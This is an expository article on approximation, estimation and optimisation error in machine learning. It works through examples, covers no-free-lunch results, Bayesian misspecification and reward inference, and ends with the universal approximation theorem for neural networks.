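# Hypothesis classes and approximation error: how a model's expressive power limits the best predictor it can learn

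## Hypothesis classes and the three parts of a predictor's error

In machine learning, a *predictor* is a function that takes an input and returns a prediction, such as a price for a house or a label for a photograph. A learning algorithm uses examples to choose a predictor from a fixed set of functions, its *hypothesis class*. In linear regression with one input, the class is the set of straight lines. For a neural network, it is every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights. If the best possible predictor lies outside the class, the algorithm cannot return it, even with more examples or longer training. The *approximation error* is how much worse the best predictor in the class does than the best possible predictor.

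Two other things limit a trained predictor. The algorithm has only a finite sample of examples, and training may stop before it finds the best fit to that sample. Learning theorists define all three shortfalls exactly, and they add up to the predictor's total shortfall.

### Risk and the best possible predictor

Suppose that pairs of an input x and an output y follow a fixed probability distribution that the learner does not know. A *loss function* assigns a number to the error in each prediction. For numerical outputs, the usual choice is the squared loss, the squared difference between the prediction and y. The *risk* of a predictor f, written R(f), is its expected loss on a new example from this distribution.

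The *Bayes predictor*, written $f^*$, has the lowest risk of all functions, and its risk is the *Bayes risk*. The Bayes risk is usually above zero, because one input can go with different outputs. Niyogi and Girosi (1994), in *On the Relationship Between Generalization Error, Hypothesis Complexity, and Sample Complexity*, give the example of a robot arm: measurement noise can produce two different torque readings for the same configuration of the joints. Under squared loss the Bayes predictor returns the average output for each input, and the risk of any predictor f splits in two:

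$$R(f) = E[(f^*(x)-f(x))^2] + E[(y-f^*(x))^2]$$

The last term, the Bayes risk, does not involve f, so no choice of predictor can lower it. The first term is the *excess risk*, R(f) minus the Bayes risk, and it is the only part a learner can reduce.

For example, let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let y be x² plus noise with mean zero and variance 0.01. The Bayes predictor is the curve x² and the Bayes risk is 0.01. A predictor with a risk of 0.019 has an excess risk of 0.009, so more than half of its risk comes from noise.

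### What the class costs

Now let the hypothesis class be all straight lines. The covariance of x and x² is 1/12, and so is the variance of x, so the line with the lowest risk has slope 1. It passes through the mean point (1/2, 1/3), so its equation is y = x − 1/6. This line is the *best-in-class predictor*. It is too low at both ends of the interval and too high in the middle. Its average squared distance from x² is 1/180, or about 0.0056, which is the approximation error of straight lines on this problem.

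In general, the approximation error is the lowest risk attainable in the class minus the Bayes risk. However, a class may have no best member. For example, smooth S-shaped curves can get arbitrarily close to a sudden step by growing steeper, but none of them is a step. *Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) therefore uses the infimum, the level that the risks in the class approach without necessarily reaching it. Bach also notes that a useful bound on the error requires assumptions about the target. Lines fit 3x + 1 exactly but x² badly, and the best line's error on x² would be ten thousand times smaller if the inputs spanned an interval a tenth as long.

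### Adding the sample and the training run

The learner cannot search for the best line directly, because risk is an average over an unknown distribution. It can compute the *empirical risk*, the average loss over its n training examples. The standard method, *empirical risk minimisation*, returns the member of the class with the lowest empirical risk, which here is the least-squares line through the sample, $f_n$. Its risk exceeds that of the best line by the *estimation error*, which for large n averages about 0.034/n. Of this, 0.020/n comes from the noise, because the line has two fitted numbers and each adds the noise variance divided by n. The other 0.014/n comes from the curvature. Points on a parabola deviate from any straight line, and these deviations shift the fitted line from sample to sample, much as noise does.

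Training may also stop before it reaches $f_n$. Suppose it stops at a line that still passes through the mean but has a slope 0.2 too small. The extra risk, called the *optimisation error*, is 0.2² times the variance of x, or about 0.0033.

The machine-learning researchers Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, a 2007 paper, put the three together. Write $f_F$ for the best-in-class predictor and $\tilde f$ for the one that training returns. Start from the excess risk of $\tilde f$, then add and subtract the risks of the two predictors in between:

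$$R(\tilde f)-R(f^*) = [R(f_F)-R(f^*)] + [R(f_n)-R(f_F)] + [R(\tilde f)-R(f_n)]$$

The brackets are the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors, in that order. The decomposition holds for any loss function and any hypothesis class because the middle terms cancel. Bottou and Bousquet then average over random training sets, since both $f_n$ and $\tilde f$ depend on the training set.

The approximation error is never negative, because no function beats the Bayes predictor. The estimation error is never negative either, because $f_n$ belongs to the class and $f_F$ has the lowest risk there. Rosenberg (2018) points out in *Excess Risk Decomposition* that the optimisation error can be negative. Since $f_n$ has the lowest *empirical* risk, stopping training early never improves the fit to the sample, but it can lower the risk. Suppose the best line has slope 1, a small sample produces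 a line with slope 1.3, and training stops at 1.1, with both lines at the right height in the middle of the interval. The risk falls by (0.3² − 0.1²)/12, so the optimisation error is about −0.0067. The returned line still belongs to the class, so a negative optimisation error can at most cancel the estimation error, and it leaves the approximation error unchanged.

Sources divide the error differently, though the approximation error is the same quantity in all of these accounts. *ERM with finite hypothesis classes* (Sutherland, 2023) defines the estimation error for whatever predictor the algorithm returns, so it includes the optimisation error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the optimisation error as the gap in empirical risk, which is never negative, and replaces the estimation error with the largest gap between risk and empirical risk anywhere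 in the class. The sum of its three terms, with that largest gap counted twice, is an upper bound on the excess risk rather than its exact value.

However, whether an error counts as approximation error depends on which predictors the class includes. Suppose a rule caps the slope at 0.8. The best permitted line then has slope 0.8, and the same 0.0033 that came from stopping early now counts as approximation error. Bach therefore separates the error caused by limiting the size of the parameters, which a looser limit removes, from the error caused by the model's form, which remains.

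### Which remedy removes which error

The table starts with the line whose training on 100 examples stopped early, then changes one thing at a time. The last row assumes that training on the larger class leaves the same tilt and so returns roughly x² − 0.2(x − 1/2).

| Setting | Approximation | Estimation | Optimisation | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, 100 examples, slope 0.2 short | 0.0056 | 0.0003 | 0.0033 | 0.0092 |
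| 10,000 examples | 0.0056 | under 0.00001 | 0.0033 | 0.0089 |
| Training to the end | 0.0056 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.0059 |
| An x² term in the class | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

A hundred times more data lowers the excess risk by about 4%. Only the x² term removes the largest entry.

An extra parameter normally raises the estimation error. Here it lowers it slightly, from 0.034/n to 0.030/n, because the noise now affects three fitted parameters but the curvature no longer adds to the scatter of the points around the fit. The usual increase appears when the class grows well past what the problem needs. Sutherland contrasts lines with polynomials of degree twenty on a quadratic truth. Those polynomials have no approximation error, but they have 21 coefficients to estimate, which in this example gives an estimation error of about 0.21/n for large n.

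Nobody can fill in such a table for a real task, because that requires knowing the true distribution, the Bayes predictor and the best member of the class. Rosenberg avoids this difficulty by using an artificial problem. Points fall uniformly in a square, and 90% of them are orange on one side of the diagonal and 10% on the other, so the Bayes risk is an error rate of 0.1. The classes are decision trees of increasing depth, which can cut the square only horizontally and vertically, so they have to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. The best tree of depth 1 is wrong 30% of the time, which gives an approximation error of 0.2. Each further level halves the approximation error, down to 0.025 at depth 4.

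Trees that Rosenberg fitted to 1,024 examples had error rates of 0.176 at depth 3, 0.144 at depth 4 and 0.162 at depth 8. The depth-8 tree had an approximation error of 0.002, and nearly all of its excess error came from the sample and the fitting. With 8,192 examples, its error rate fell to 0.121, which is lower than the 0.125 that the best possible depth-4 tree would reach with any amount of data.

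### Class size, sample size and computing time

Bottou and Bousquet tabulate how the errors and computing time typically change. A larger class lowers the approximation error, raises the estimation error and takes longer to train. More examples lower the estimation error but also increase training time. A looser training tolerance, which lets the algorithm stop further from the best fit to the sample, raises the optimisation error and saves time. They give no direction for the effect of class size or sample size on the optimisation error. These tendencies have exceptions. In the example with the x² term, a larger class had a smaller estimation error.

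The learner chooses a class, a number of examples and an optimisation tolerance to minimise the sum of the three errors, subject to limits on the available examples and computing time. In what Bottou and Bousquet call a *small-scale* problem, the examples run out first. The learner then has time to make the optimisation error negligible, which leaves a trade-off between approximation and estimation error. In a *large-scale* problem, computing time runs out first. Optimising less precisely can then reduce the total error, because the time saved is used to process more examples.

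They work this out for several training methods, including gradient descent, which reads all n examples before each adjustment of the parameters, and stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts them after every example. Gradient descent needs far fewer steps to fit the sample to within a small tolerance ρ, because its step count grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ rather than with 1/ρ. But each of its steps takes n times as much computation, whereas the time stochastic gradient descent needs to reach a given tolerance does not grow with n. Stochastic gradient descent therefore ends up with the lower risk, even though it is worse at minimising the error on the sample.

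The analysis covers classes that are linear in their parameters, with convex losses, so it does not transfer directly to deep networks. It also holds the class fixed. The times it gives are how long an optimiser needs to bring the excess risk within a constant multiple of the approximation error plus a small ε, and a faster optimiser reduces only the ε. Bottou and Bousquet deliberately set the approximation error aside, because choosing a class would have meant dealing with "the thorny issue of feature selection".

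### Where the split came from

The two-part version, without optimisation error, is much older. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, traces the foundations of statistical learning theory to a short 1968 paper by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the proceedings of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, credit the split itself to a 1974 book by the same pair. Vapnik handled the trade-off with *structural risk minimisation*, which arranges the classes in a nested sequence, as quadratics contain lines and cubics contain quadratics. The learner then chooses both a class and a predictor within it, weighing the fit to the sample against the capacity of the class. Vapnik's 1991 conference paper, *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, presents this as a second principle of learning alongside empirical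 risk minimisation and tests the ideas on reading zip codes.

Neural network researchers arrived at the split in the early 1990s. Niyogi and Girosi observe that until then, people had studied what a network can represent separately from how many examples it needs. In his 2004 class slides, *Approximation Error and Approximation Theory*, Girosi credits Andrew Barron as the first to spell out the two parts clearly. In *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, Barron (1994) bounds the error of a network with one hidden layer by the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the number of units grows and one that rises.

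Niyogi and Girosi prove a bound of the same form for networks that sum bell-shaped functions. Their proof assumes that training finds the best fit to the sample, but they acknowledge that gradient methods usually find only a local optimum in practice, and that finding even an approximate solution may be computationally intractable. Bottou and Bousquet's third term accounts for the error from not reaching the best fit.

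### Why the approximation error is not the bias

Barron also writes "approximation error (bias)" and "estimation error (variance)", and a well-known survey by von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), *Statistical Learning Theory*, presents the terms in each pair as synonyms. Brown and Ali collect more than a dozen published examples of this usage and show that it is mistaken.

Bias and variance are defined by imagining many training sets of the same size, training a predictor on each, and averaging the predictors input by input. Under squared loss, the *bias* is the average squared distance between this averaged predictor and the Bayes predictor, and the *variance* is the average squared distance between the individual predictors and the averaged one. The approximation error instead compares the Bayes predictor with the best predictor in the class, which need not be the averaged predictor. Brown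 and Ali's main theorem is that the bias equals the approximation error plus the *estimation bias*, which is the risk of the averaged predictor minus the risk of the best predictor in the class. The variance is the rest of the estimation error plus the optimisation error.

For least-squares lines, the bias and the approximation error are nearly equal. An average of lines is also a line, and in the x² example the average fitted line is close to x − 1/6, so both errors are about 0.0056. Brown and Ali treat the two as exactly equal for least squares, but with random inputs and a curved true function they differ by a term that shrinks like 1/n². If every training run stops with the slope 0.2 too small, the bias rises to 0.0089 and the approximation error stays the same.

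The bias can also be smaller than the approximation error. A regression stump is a function with one threshold and a constant value on each side of it. Brown and Ali average two stumps, with thresholds at 1.6 and 2.1. The average has three levels, so it is not a stump, and it fits the data better than any stump can. The estimation bias is then negative.

They also fitted regression trees of increasing depth to 1,000 random samples of 100 points each, drawn from a noisy, wavy curve. Beyond depth 6 the bias was zero, but the measured approximation error was not. They took the best of the 1,000 fitted trees as the best in the class, and a tree with freely chosen cuts would do at least as well, so the measured error can only overstate the true one, though the algebra does not depend on its size.

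If a hypothesis class is closed under the relevant kind of averaging, as the class of lines is, its bias is never below its approximation error. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks of a fixed size, because representing the average of two networks generally takes a network twice as wide. A low measured bias is therefore weak evidence that a network's class contains a predictor close to the Bayes predictor.

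The approximation–estimation split holds for any loss, but only some losses allow a clean bias–variance split, in which the variance does not depend on the labels and the terms add up to the expected risk. Brown and Ali left open which losses do. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, answered the question for continuous, non-negative losses that are zero only when prediction and label agree. Among these, only the Bregman divergences, and losses that an invertible change of variables turns into Bregman divergences, allow a clean split. Bregman divergences include squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence behind the cross-entropy loss. Absolute error and the count of wrong labels do not allow a clean split.

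## What a learner returns when the best predictor is outside its class

A hypothesis class that contains the Bayes predictor is *well-specified* and has no approximation error. Any other class is *misspecified*. Nearly every class used in practice is misspecified to some degree, because people who choose straight lines or a network of a certain size rarely know the form of the true relationship. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, observes that a statistical model almost never matches exactly how the data arose, and that even very complex models can be wrong. With enough data, a learner with a misspecified class usually returns the member of the class closest to the truth, but which member is closest depends on the loss function and on the inputs in the training data.

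### Targets that a class rules out

Shallow decision trees were only too small a class for the diagonal boundary, but other classes can't represent a target because of their form. *Exclusive-or* takes two bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A linear classifier computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c from the bits a and b, and outputs 1 if the score is positive. To compute exclusive-or, it would need positive scores for (0,1) and (1,0), and scores that are not positive for (0,0) and (1,1). But the scores in each pair add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so no weights work. If the four inputs are equally likely, the best linear classifier gets one of them wrong, so its approximation error is 25%. The score a + b − 2ab, which includes a product of the two bits, removes the error.

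Some graph neural networks cannot distinguish certain graphs. Their input is a set of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In the *message-passing* type, each node has a vector of numbers, which the network recomputes in every round from the node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors. After the last round, the network combines all the vectors into one output. Suppose six nodes with identical starting vectors are linked either into one ring or into two separate triangles. Every node has two neighbours in both graphs, so after each round all the nodes in both graphs have the same vector. The network must therefore give both graphs the same output, whatever its weights and however many rounds it runs. If a task labels the ring 1 and the triangles 0, and both are equally common, the best network in the class is wrong half the time.

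*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves that if a network of this type can tell any two graphs apart, so can the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, which repeatedly recolours each node according to its neighbours' colours and then compares the counts of each colour. The remedies listed in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (2022) all change the form of the class, for example by adding richer node features or by running the network on sampled subgraphs. According to the survey *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021), some higher-order networks can represent any continuous, bounded function of a graph that does not depend on how its nodes are numbered.

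Missing information in the input raises the Bayes risk, which no change of class can lower. If the learner sees only the first bit of an exclusive-or, the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every predictor is wrong half the time and the Bayes risk is 50%. With both bits in the input, the linear classifier's 25% error is approximation error. Confusing the ring with the triangles is also approximation error, because the input includes the links that distinguish them. If the input were only a list of each graph's neighbour counts, the same confusion would be Bayes risk.

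*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines the approximation error as the lowest risk in the class, without subtracting the Bayes risk. Under this definition, hiding a bit does raise the approximation error.

### Why a learner cannot use every function

The class of all functions from inputs to labels contains every target, so its approximation error is always zero. The *no-free-lunch theorem* shows why this does not guarantee that a learner returns a good predictor. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version for learning algorithms that label inputs 0 or 1. For any such algorithm and any sample size below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some function makes no errors, yet with probability at least 1/7 the algorithm returns a predictor that is wrong at least 1/8 of the time.

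The proof takes 2m equally likely inputs and considers every possible labelling of them. A sample of m examples leaves at least m inputs unseen. For any unseen input, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that input. Both labellings in a pair produce the same sample, so the algorithm returns the same predictor for both, and that predictor is wrong about the chosen input under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the algorithm is therefore wrong on half of the unseen inputs, which is at least a quarter of all inputs, so its expected risk is at least 1/4 under at least one labelling. Since risk never exceeds 1, the risk under that labelling is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Hirata's *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2026) is a machine-checked proof of this version.

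If there are k times as many possible inputs as examples, a learner's worst-case average error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k), which approaches the error of random guessing as k grows. With infinitely many possible inputs, no sample size is enough to learn the class of all functions. That class has no approximation error, but its estimation error has no useful bound.

The theorem rules out a single sample size that works for every distribution, but a learner can still make slow progress on each one. If a predictor averages the outputs of the nearest training examples, its risk approaches the Bayes risk on any distribution as long as the number of neighbours grows slowly with the sample size. Without some assumption about the distribution, though, nobody can tell how many examples this will take.

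An older version of the theorem, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, has a more sceptical reading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Every prediction rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error rate of 1/2, and Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent.

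Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion because assigning equal probability to all histories amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, after two tasty breakfasts, the third is still as likely to be bad as tasty. They accept that any rule that maps data alone to predictions must favour some possibilities over others. But empirical risk minimisation takes a hypothesis class as a second input, and it is justified because it does well relative to whichever class the user chooses. The class then contains the assumptions about the world, and the approximation error is the error that results when those assumptions are wrong.

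Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that one assumption can serve in all interesting domains, namely that the target is compressible, meaning that a short program could generate it. This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because most of the labellings in its proof are not compressible.

### The closest member depends on the inputs and the loss

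Since excess risk under squared loss is an average squared distance, the best-in-class predictor is the member of the class nearest to the Bayes predictor:

$$f_F = \arg\min_{f \in F} E[(f^*(x) - f(x))^2]$$

The line with the least squared error is the *projection* of the target onto the set of lines, like the foot of a perpendicular from a point to a plane. For the target x² on the interval from 0 to 1, that line is x − 1/6. The remainder, x² − x + 1/6, averages zero and is uncorrelated with x, so no change in the line's height or slope can reduce the error.

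The expectation is an average over inputs, so the input distribution determines how much each part of the curve counts. Suppose x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 2 and the target is still x². The best line is then 2x − 2/3, with an approximation error of 16/180, or about 0.089. The best line for the shorter interval differs from this one by x − 1/2, whose average square is 7/12, so its total error on the longer interval is about 0.67.

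| Predictor | Error for x in [0, 1] | Error for x in [0, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| x − 1/6 (best line on [0, 1]) | 0.0056 | 0.67 |
| 2x − 2/3 (best line on [0, 2]) | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| x² (best quadratic on both) | 0 | 0 |

A quadratic class has the same optimum on both intervals because it contains the target. Tian's (2024) lecture notes give the general argument for probability models. If the class contains the true model, that model has the lowest expected log loss at every input, so it has the lowest average under any distribution of inputs. With a misspecified class, reducing errors at some inputs means accepting errors at others, and the best compromise depends on the distribution of inputs.

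*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs when the relationship between input and output stays the same. Tian credits the first analysis of its effect to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Shimodaira's remedy for a misspecified class is to multiply each training example's loss by a weight, the probability density of its input when the predictor is used divided by its density in training. Suppose the training inputs cover 0 to 2 but the predictor will be used only on inputs from 0 to 1. The weights are then 2 below 1 and 0 above it, and the fitted line approaches x − 1/6. This discards half the examples and so roughly doubles the estimation error. The method fails if training covers only 0 to 1 and the predictor is used on 0 to 2, because weights cannot make up for the missing examples between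 1 and 2.

Even when the class is well specified, estimation error can be larger outside the training interval. With noise variance 0.01, a least-squares quadratic fitted to n examples on [0, 1] has an estimation error of about 0.03/n on that interval and about 1.29/n on [0, 2]. With 100 examples, its error on [0, 2] is about 0.013, compared with 0.67 for the line.

The best predictor in the class also depends on the loss function. For the noiseless target x² on [0, 1], the best line is x − 1/6 under squared loss and x − 3/16 under absolute loss. Both lines have slope 1, but squared loss sets the intercept at the mean of x² − x and absolute loss sets it at the median. The best quadratic is x² under either loss.

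### Bayesian learning with a wrong model

A *Bayesian* learner, whose class consists of probability models of the data, returns a weight for each model instead of a single model. It starts with a prior probability for each model, multiplies it by the probability that the model assigned to the observed data, and rescales the results to add up to 1. These weights are the *posterior*. The relevant distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average extra log loss from predicting with a model instead of the true distribution.

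Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates near the models with the smallest divergence from the truth, so Bayesian learning is then also a projection. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, shows that if there are several closest models, the posterior need not converge.

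Suppose, for example, that a coin is fair but the class contains only two models, with a probability of heads of 1/4 or 3/4. Both models are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds equal 3 to the power of heads minus tails. After 10,000 tosses, the gap between heads and tails is typically around 100, and the posterior is almost entirely on one model. The lead switches between heads and tails again and again, and the posterior swings between the two models with it.

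Jewson notes that the influence of a badly chosen prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a wrong model generally does not. The posterior may also narrow at the wrong rate, so that a 95% interval no longer contains the closest parameter in 95% of samples. A few observations can change which model is closest, because log loss grows without limit as the predicted probability of an observation approaches zero. Jewson reviews methods that replace log loss in the Bayesian update with a less sensitive loss. Many of these losses lead to the same parameters as log loss when the class is well-specified, though less efficiently, but to different parameters when it is misspecified.

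Sometimes the posterior moves away from the closest model even when that model has a substantial prior probability. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) generated each data point with a fair coin. On heads, x was uniform between −1 and 1 and y was noise around zero. On tails, both x and y were exactly zero. The class consisted of polynomials of various degrees, all assuming the same amount of noise at every x. It included the true average output, zero everywhere, so the models were wrong only about the noise. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior shifted towards polynomials of higher and higher degree, which predicted badly under squared loss.

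Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the failure to averaging. Unlike any single member, a mixture of many polynomials can have more spread at some inputs than at others. In these experiments the mixture had a lower log loss than the best member, so the update favored it, even though its average prediction was poor. They propose raising the probability of the data to a power below 1 before the update, which gives the prior more influence. In one run with 100 points, their method set the power to about 0.4 and predicted well. They leave open how often real data cause this problem.

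### Answers from outside the class

An algorithm is *improper* if it may return a predictor outside the class it is judged against. In the coin example, neither model predicts heads with the correct probability of 1/2, but an equal mixture of the two does.

*Ensembles*, which combine several predictors by averaging or voting, use the same effect. Three linear classifiers can compute exclusive-or by majority vote. One outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1, another outputs 1 unless both bits are 1, and the last always outputs 0. The majority is 1 exactly when the first two both output 1, which is exclusive-or, even though the three classifiers are individually wrong on 25%, 25% and 50% of the inputs.

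The approximation error of such a method is that of the set of functions it can return, here all majority votes of three linear classifiers. Combining members of a class does not always help. An ensemble of message-passing networks still cannot separate the ring from the triangles, because every network in it gives both graphs the same output.

### Learning rewards from a wrong model of the human

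AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, face misspecification when they try to learn human preferences. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's goals from their behaviour and represents them as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. This requires a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how people act given what they want. Most algorithms assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with random mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no behavioural model of humans will ever be entirely correct, so the class of behaviours the algorithm considers does not contain the real one.

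Discounting is one example. Most models assume that each day of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor. Skalse and Abate cite a large literature suggesting that people discount *hyperbolically*, so that a reward's value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. Suppose a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. A learner that assumes a daily factor of 0.95 infers from the first choice that $110 is worth less than 1.053 times as much as $100, and from the second that it is worth more. No values for the two sums fit both choices. The inferred preference depends on which kind of choice is more common in the data, just as the slope of the best line depended on the range of x.

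Some wrong assumptions are harmless. A common model of human choice gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the action's reward and β measures how consistently the person picks better actions. If the true β is 2 but the learner assumes 1, it infers rewards twice as large as the real ones, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

The approximation error measures how well the class predicts behaviour, not whether the inferred reward is right, so it does not separate harmless mistakes from serious ones. A wrong reward that leads to the right behaviour is good enough for imitating a person, but not for finding out what the person wants. Skalse and Abate derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far real behaviour may depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in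 which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them.

Enlarging the class so that the learner infers the behavioural model and the reward together does not solve this problem, even if the learner favours the simplest joint explanation. Skalse and Abate cite an impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) for such learners. Degenerate explanations always remain. For example, the same behaviour fits the theory that a person perfectly pursues some goal and the theory that they want the reverse but perfectly pursue the opposite of what they want. More observations of the same kind cannot decide between these theories, because both predict the same behaviour.

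### Agents smaller than their world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Bayesian theory usually assumes *realisability*, which means that the true environment has a positive prior probability. An agent smaller than its environment cannot store a complete model of it, so none of its hypotheses is exactly true. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI avoids this problem in computable environments by assigning each of them a positive prior probability, but no computer could run AIXI.

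Enlarging the hypothesis class does not help when the outcome is chosen to contradict the learner's prediction. Demski and Garrabrant describe a map-maker who has to draw the final route of an unfinished road while the builders read the map and deliberately build a different route. Every map is then false, however many the map-maker can choose from.

One guarantee of Bayesian learning still holds without realisability. If a hypothesis has prior probability π, the learner's mixture gives any sequence of observations at least π times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The learner's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most log(1/π), however long the sequence. In the coin example the limit is log 2, or about 0.69. But this bounds the loss only relative to hypotheses in the class, all of which may predict poorly. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the posterior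 can still oscillate forever, as it does with the coin, that stated probabilities may not match frequencies, and that estimates of averages or hidden causes can be badly off. The proofs that AIXI chooses good *actions*, not just good predictions, assume realisability.

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, is a proposed reply. Its hypotheses can be incomplete descriptions of the world. In the simplest case, a hypothesis is a *credal set*, which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) defines as a closed convex set of probability distributions. For a bet with two outcomes, this is a range of probabilities. "The chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6" can be true of a process whose chances change from day to day, even if the agent could never model the changes. The agent picks the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff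 within the set. It would pay at most $40 for a ticket that pays $100 on red, whereas a Bayesian with a single estimate of 0.5 would pay up to $50.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian agent. They tested it on small decision problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In an environment where the agent had no basis for assigning probabilities, its worst-case shortfall from the best achievable reward was smaller than that of classical learning agents. When every hypothesis is a single distribution, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

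The worst-case rule makes the agent turn down bets that are favourable on average. The approach also still needs a realisability assumption, because one of the agent's sets must contain the true distribution. The set of all distributions always contains it, but the worst case over that set for any action is the worst outcome the action could ever have, however much the agent observes.

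## Proofs that large enough networks can approximate almost anything

Enlarging a class lowers the approximation error only if the larger class contains a predictor closer to the Bayes predictor. Adding rounds to a message-passing network, for example, never separates the ring from the two triangles. An ordinary neural network with a single hidden layer, by contrast, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired if it has enough units. Several mathematicians proved this result, the *universal approximation theorem*, around 1990.

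### What the theorem guarantees

A network with one hidden layer of N units takes a list x of d numbers and computes

$$g(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x + b_i)$$

Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies the *activation function* σ. The network then outputs the sum of the units' results, weighted by $v_i$. Training adjusts the weights and constants but not σ or N. A common activation function is the *ReLU*, max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

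Suppose σ is continuous and not a polynomial. Then for every continuous function f, every closed and bounded set K of inputs, and every ε > 0, some number of units N and some choice of weights give |f(x) − g(x)| < ε at every x in K. If σ is a polynomial, this fails.

George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and the team of Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White each published a version of the theorem in 1989. Cybenko's version covered S-shaped activation functions. In 1993, Moshe Leshno, Vladimir Lin, Allan Pinkus and Shimon Schocken found the exact condition on σ under which the theorem holds. Petersen and Zech (2024) prove the theorem in their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, and their version also allows σ to have a finite number of jumps.

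The theorem needs both of its restrictions. If σ(z) = z², every network is a quadratic function of its inputs, however many units it has, so it cannot approximate x³ arbitrarily well. If the inputs can be arbitrarily large, a ReLU network cannot approximate a sine wave everywhere, because its graph consists of finitely many straight pieces and the last one extends forever. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee outside the region K.

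### Building a function from ReLU units

With one input, a direct construction proves the theorem for ReLU networks. Three units make a "hat" that is zero up to a, rises to 1 at a + w, and falls back to zero at a + 2w:

$$h(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-w) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-2w)}{w}$$

We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N pieces of width w = 1/N and centre a hat on each dividing point, including the ends. We then multiply each hat by the value of f at its centre and add the results. At each dividing point, one hat equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the sum equals f. Between neighbouring dividing points, the sum is a straight line. Neighbouring hats bend at the same places and can share units, so N units and a constant are enough to compute the sum.

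Because f is continuous on a closed interval, we can choose a width w such that f changes by less than ε over any distance up to w. If neighboring dividing points are at most w apart, the straight line between them stays within ε of f. For the target x², the gap between line and curve is at most w²/4, and the average squared gap is w⁴/30. Ten units give an average squared error of about 0.000003, compared with 0.0056 for the best straight line.

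Other activation functions need a different argument. Petersen and Zech follow the one by Leshno and colleagues, which first shows that networks can approach every polynomial. For a smooth σ, the expression

$$\frac{\sigma(hx+b)-\sigma(b)}{h}$$

approaches x times the slope of σ at b as h shrinks. It takes one hidden unit and a constant. Similar combinations of more units approach x², x³ and so on, as long as the corresponding derivative of σ is not zero at some b, and only polynomials run out of non-zero derivatives. Polynomials in turn approach every continuous function on a closed interval, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885. For several inputs, sums of powers produce the products that are needed, for example xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. If σ is not smooth, adding up many slightly shifted copies of it gives a smooth function that can take its place.

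### A growing sequence of classes

Let $F_N$ be the class of networks with one hidden layer of N units. These classes are nested, since an extra unit has no effect if its output weight is zero. If the Bayes predictor is continuous and the inputs are bounded, the theorem implies that the approximation error of $F_N$ under squared loss tends to zero as N grows.

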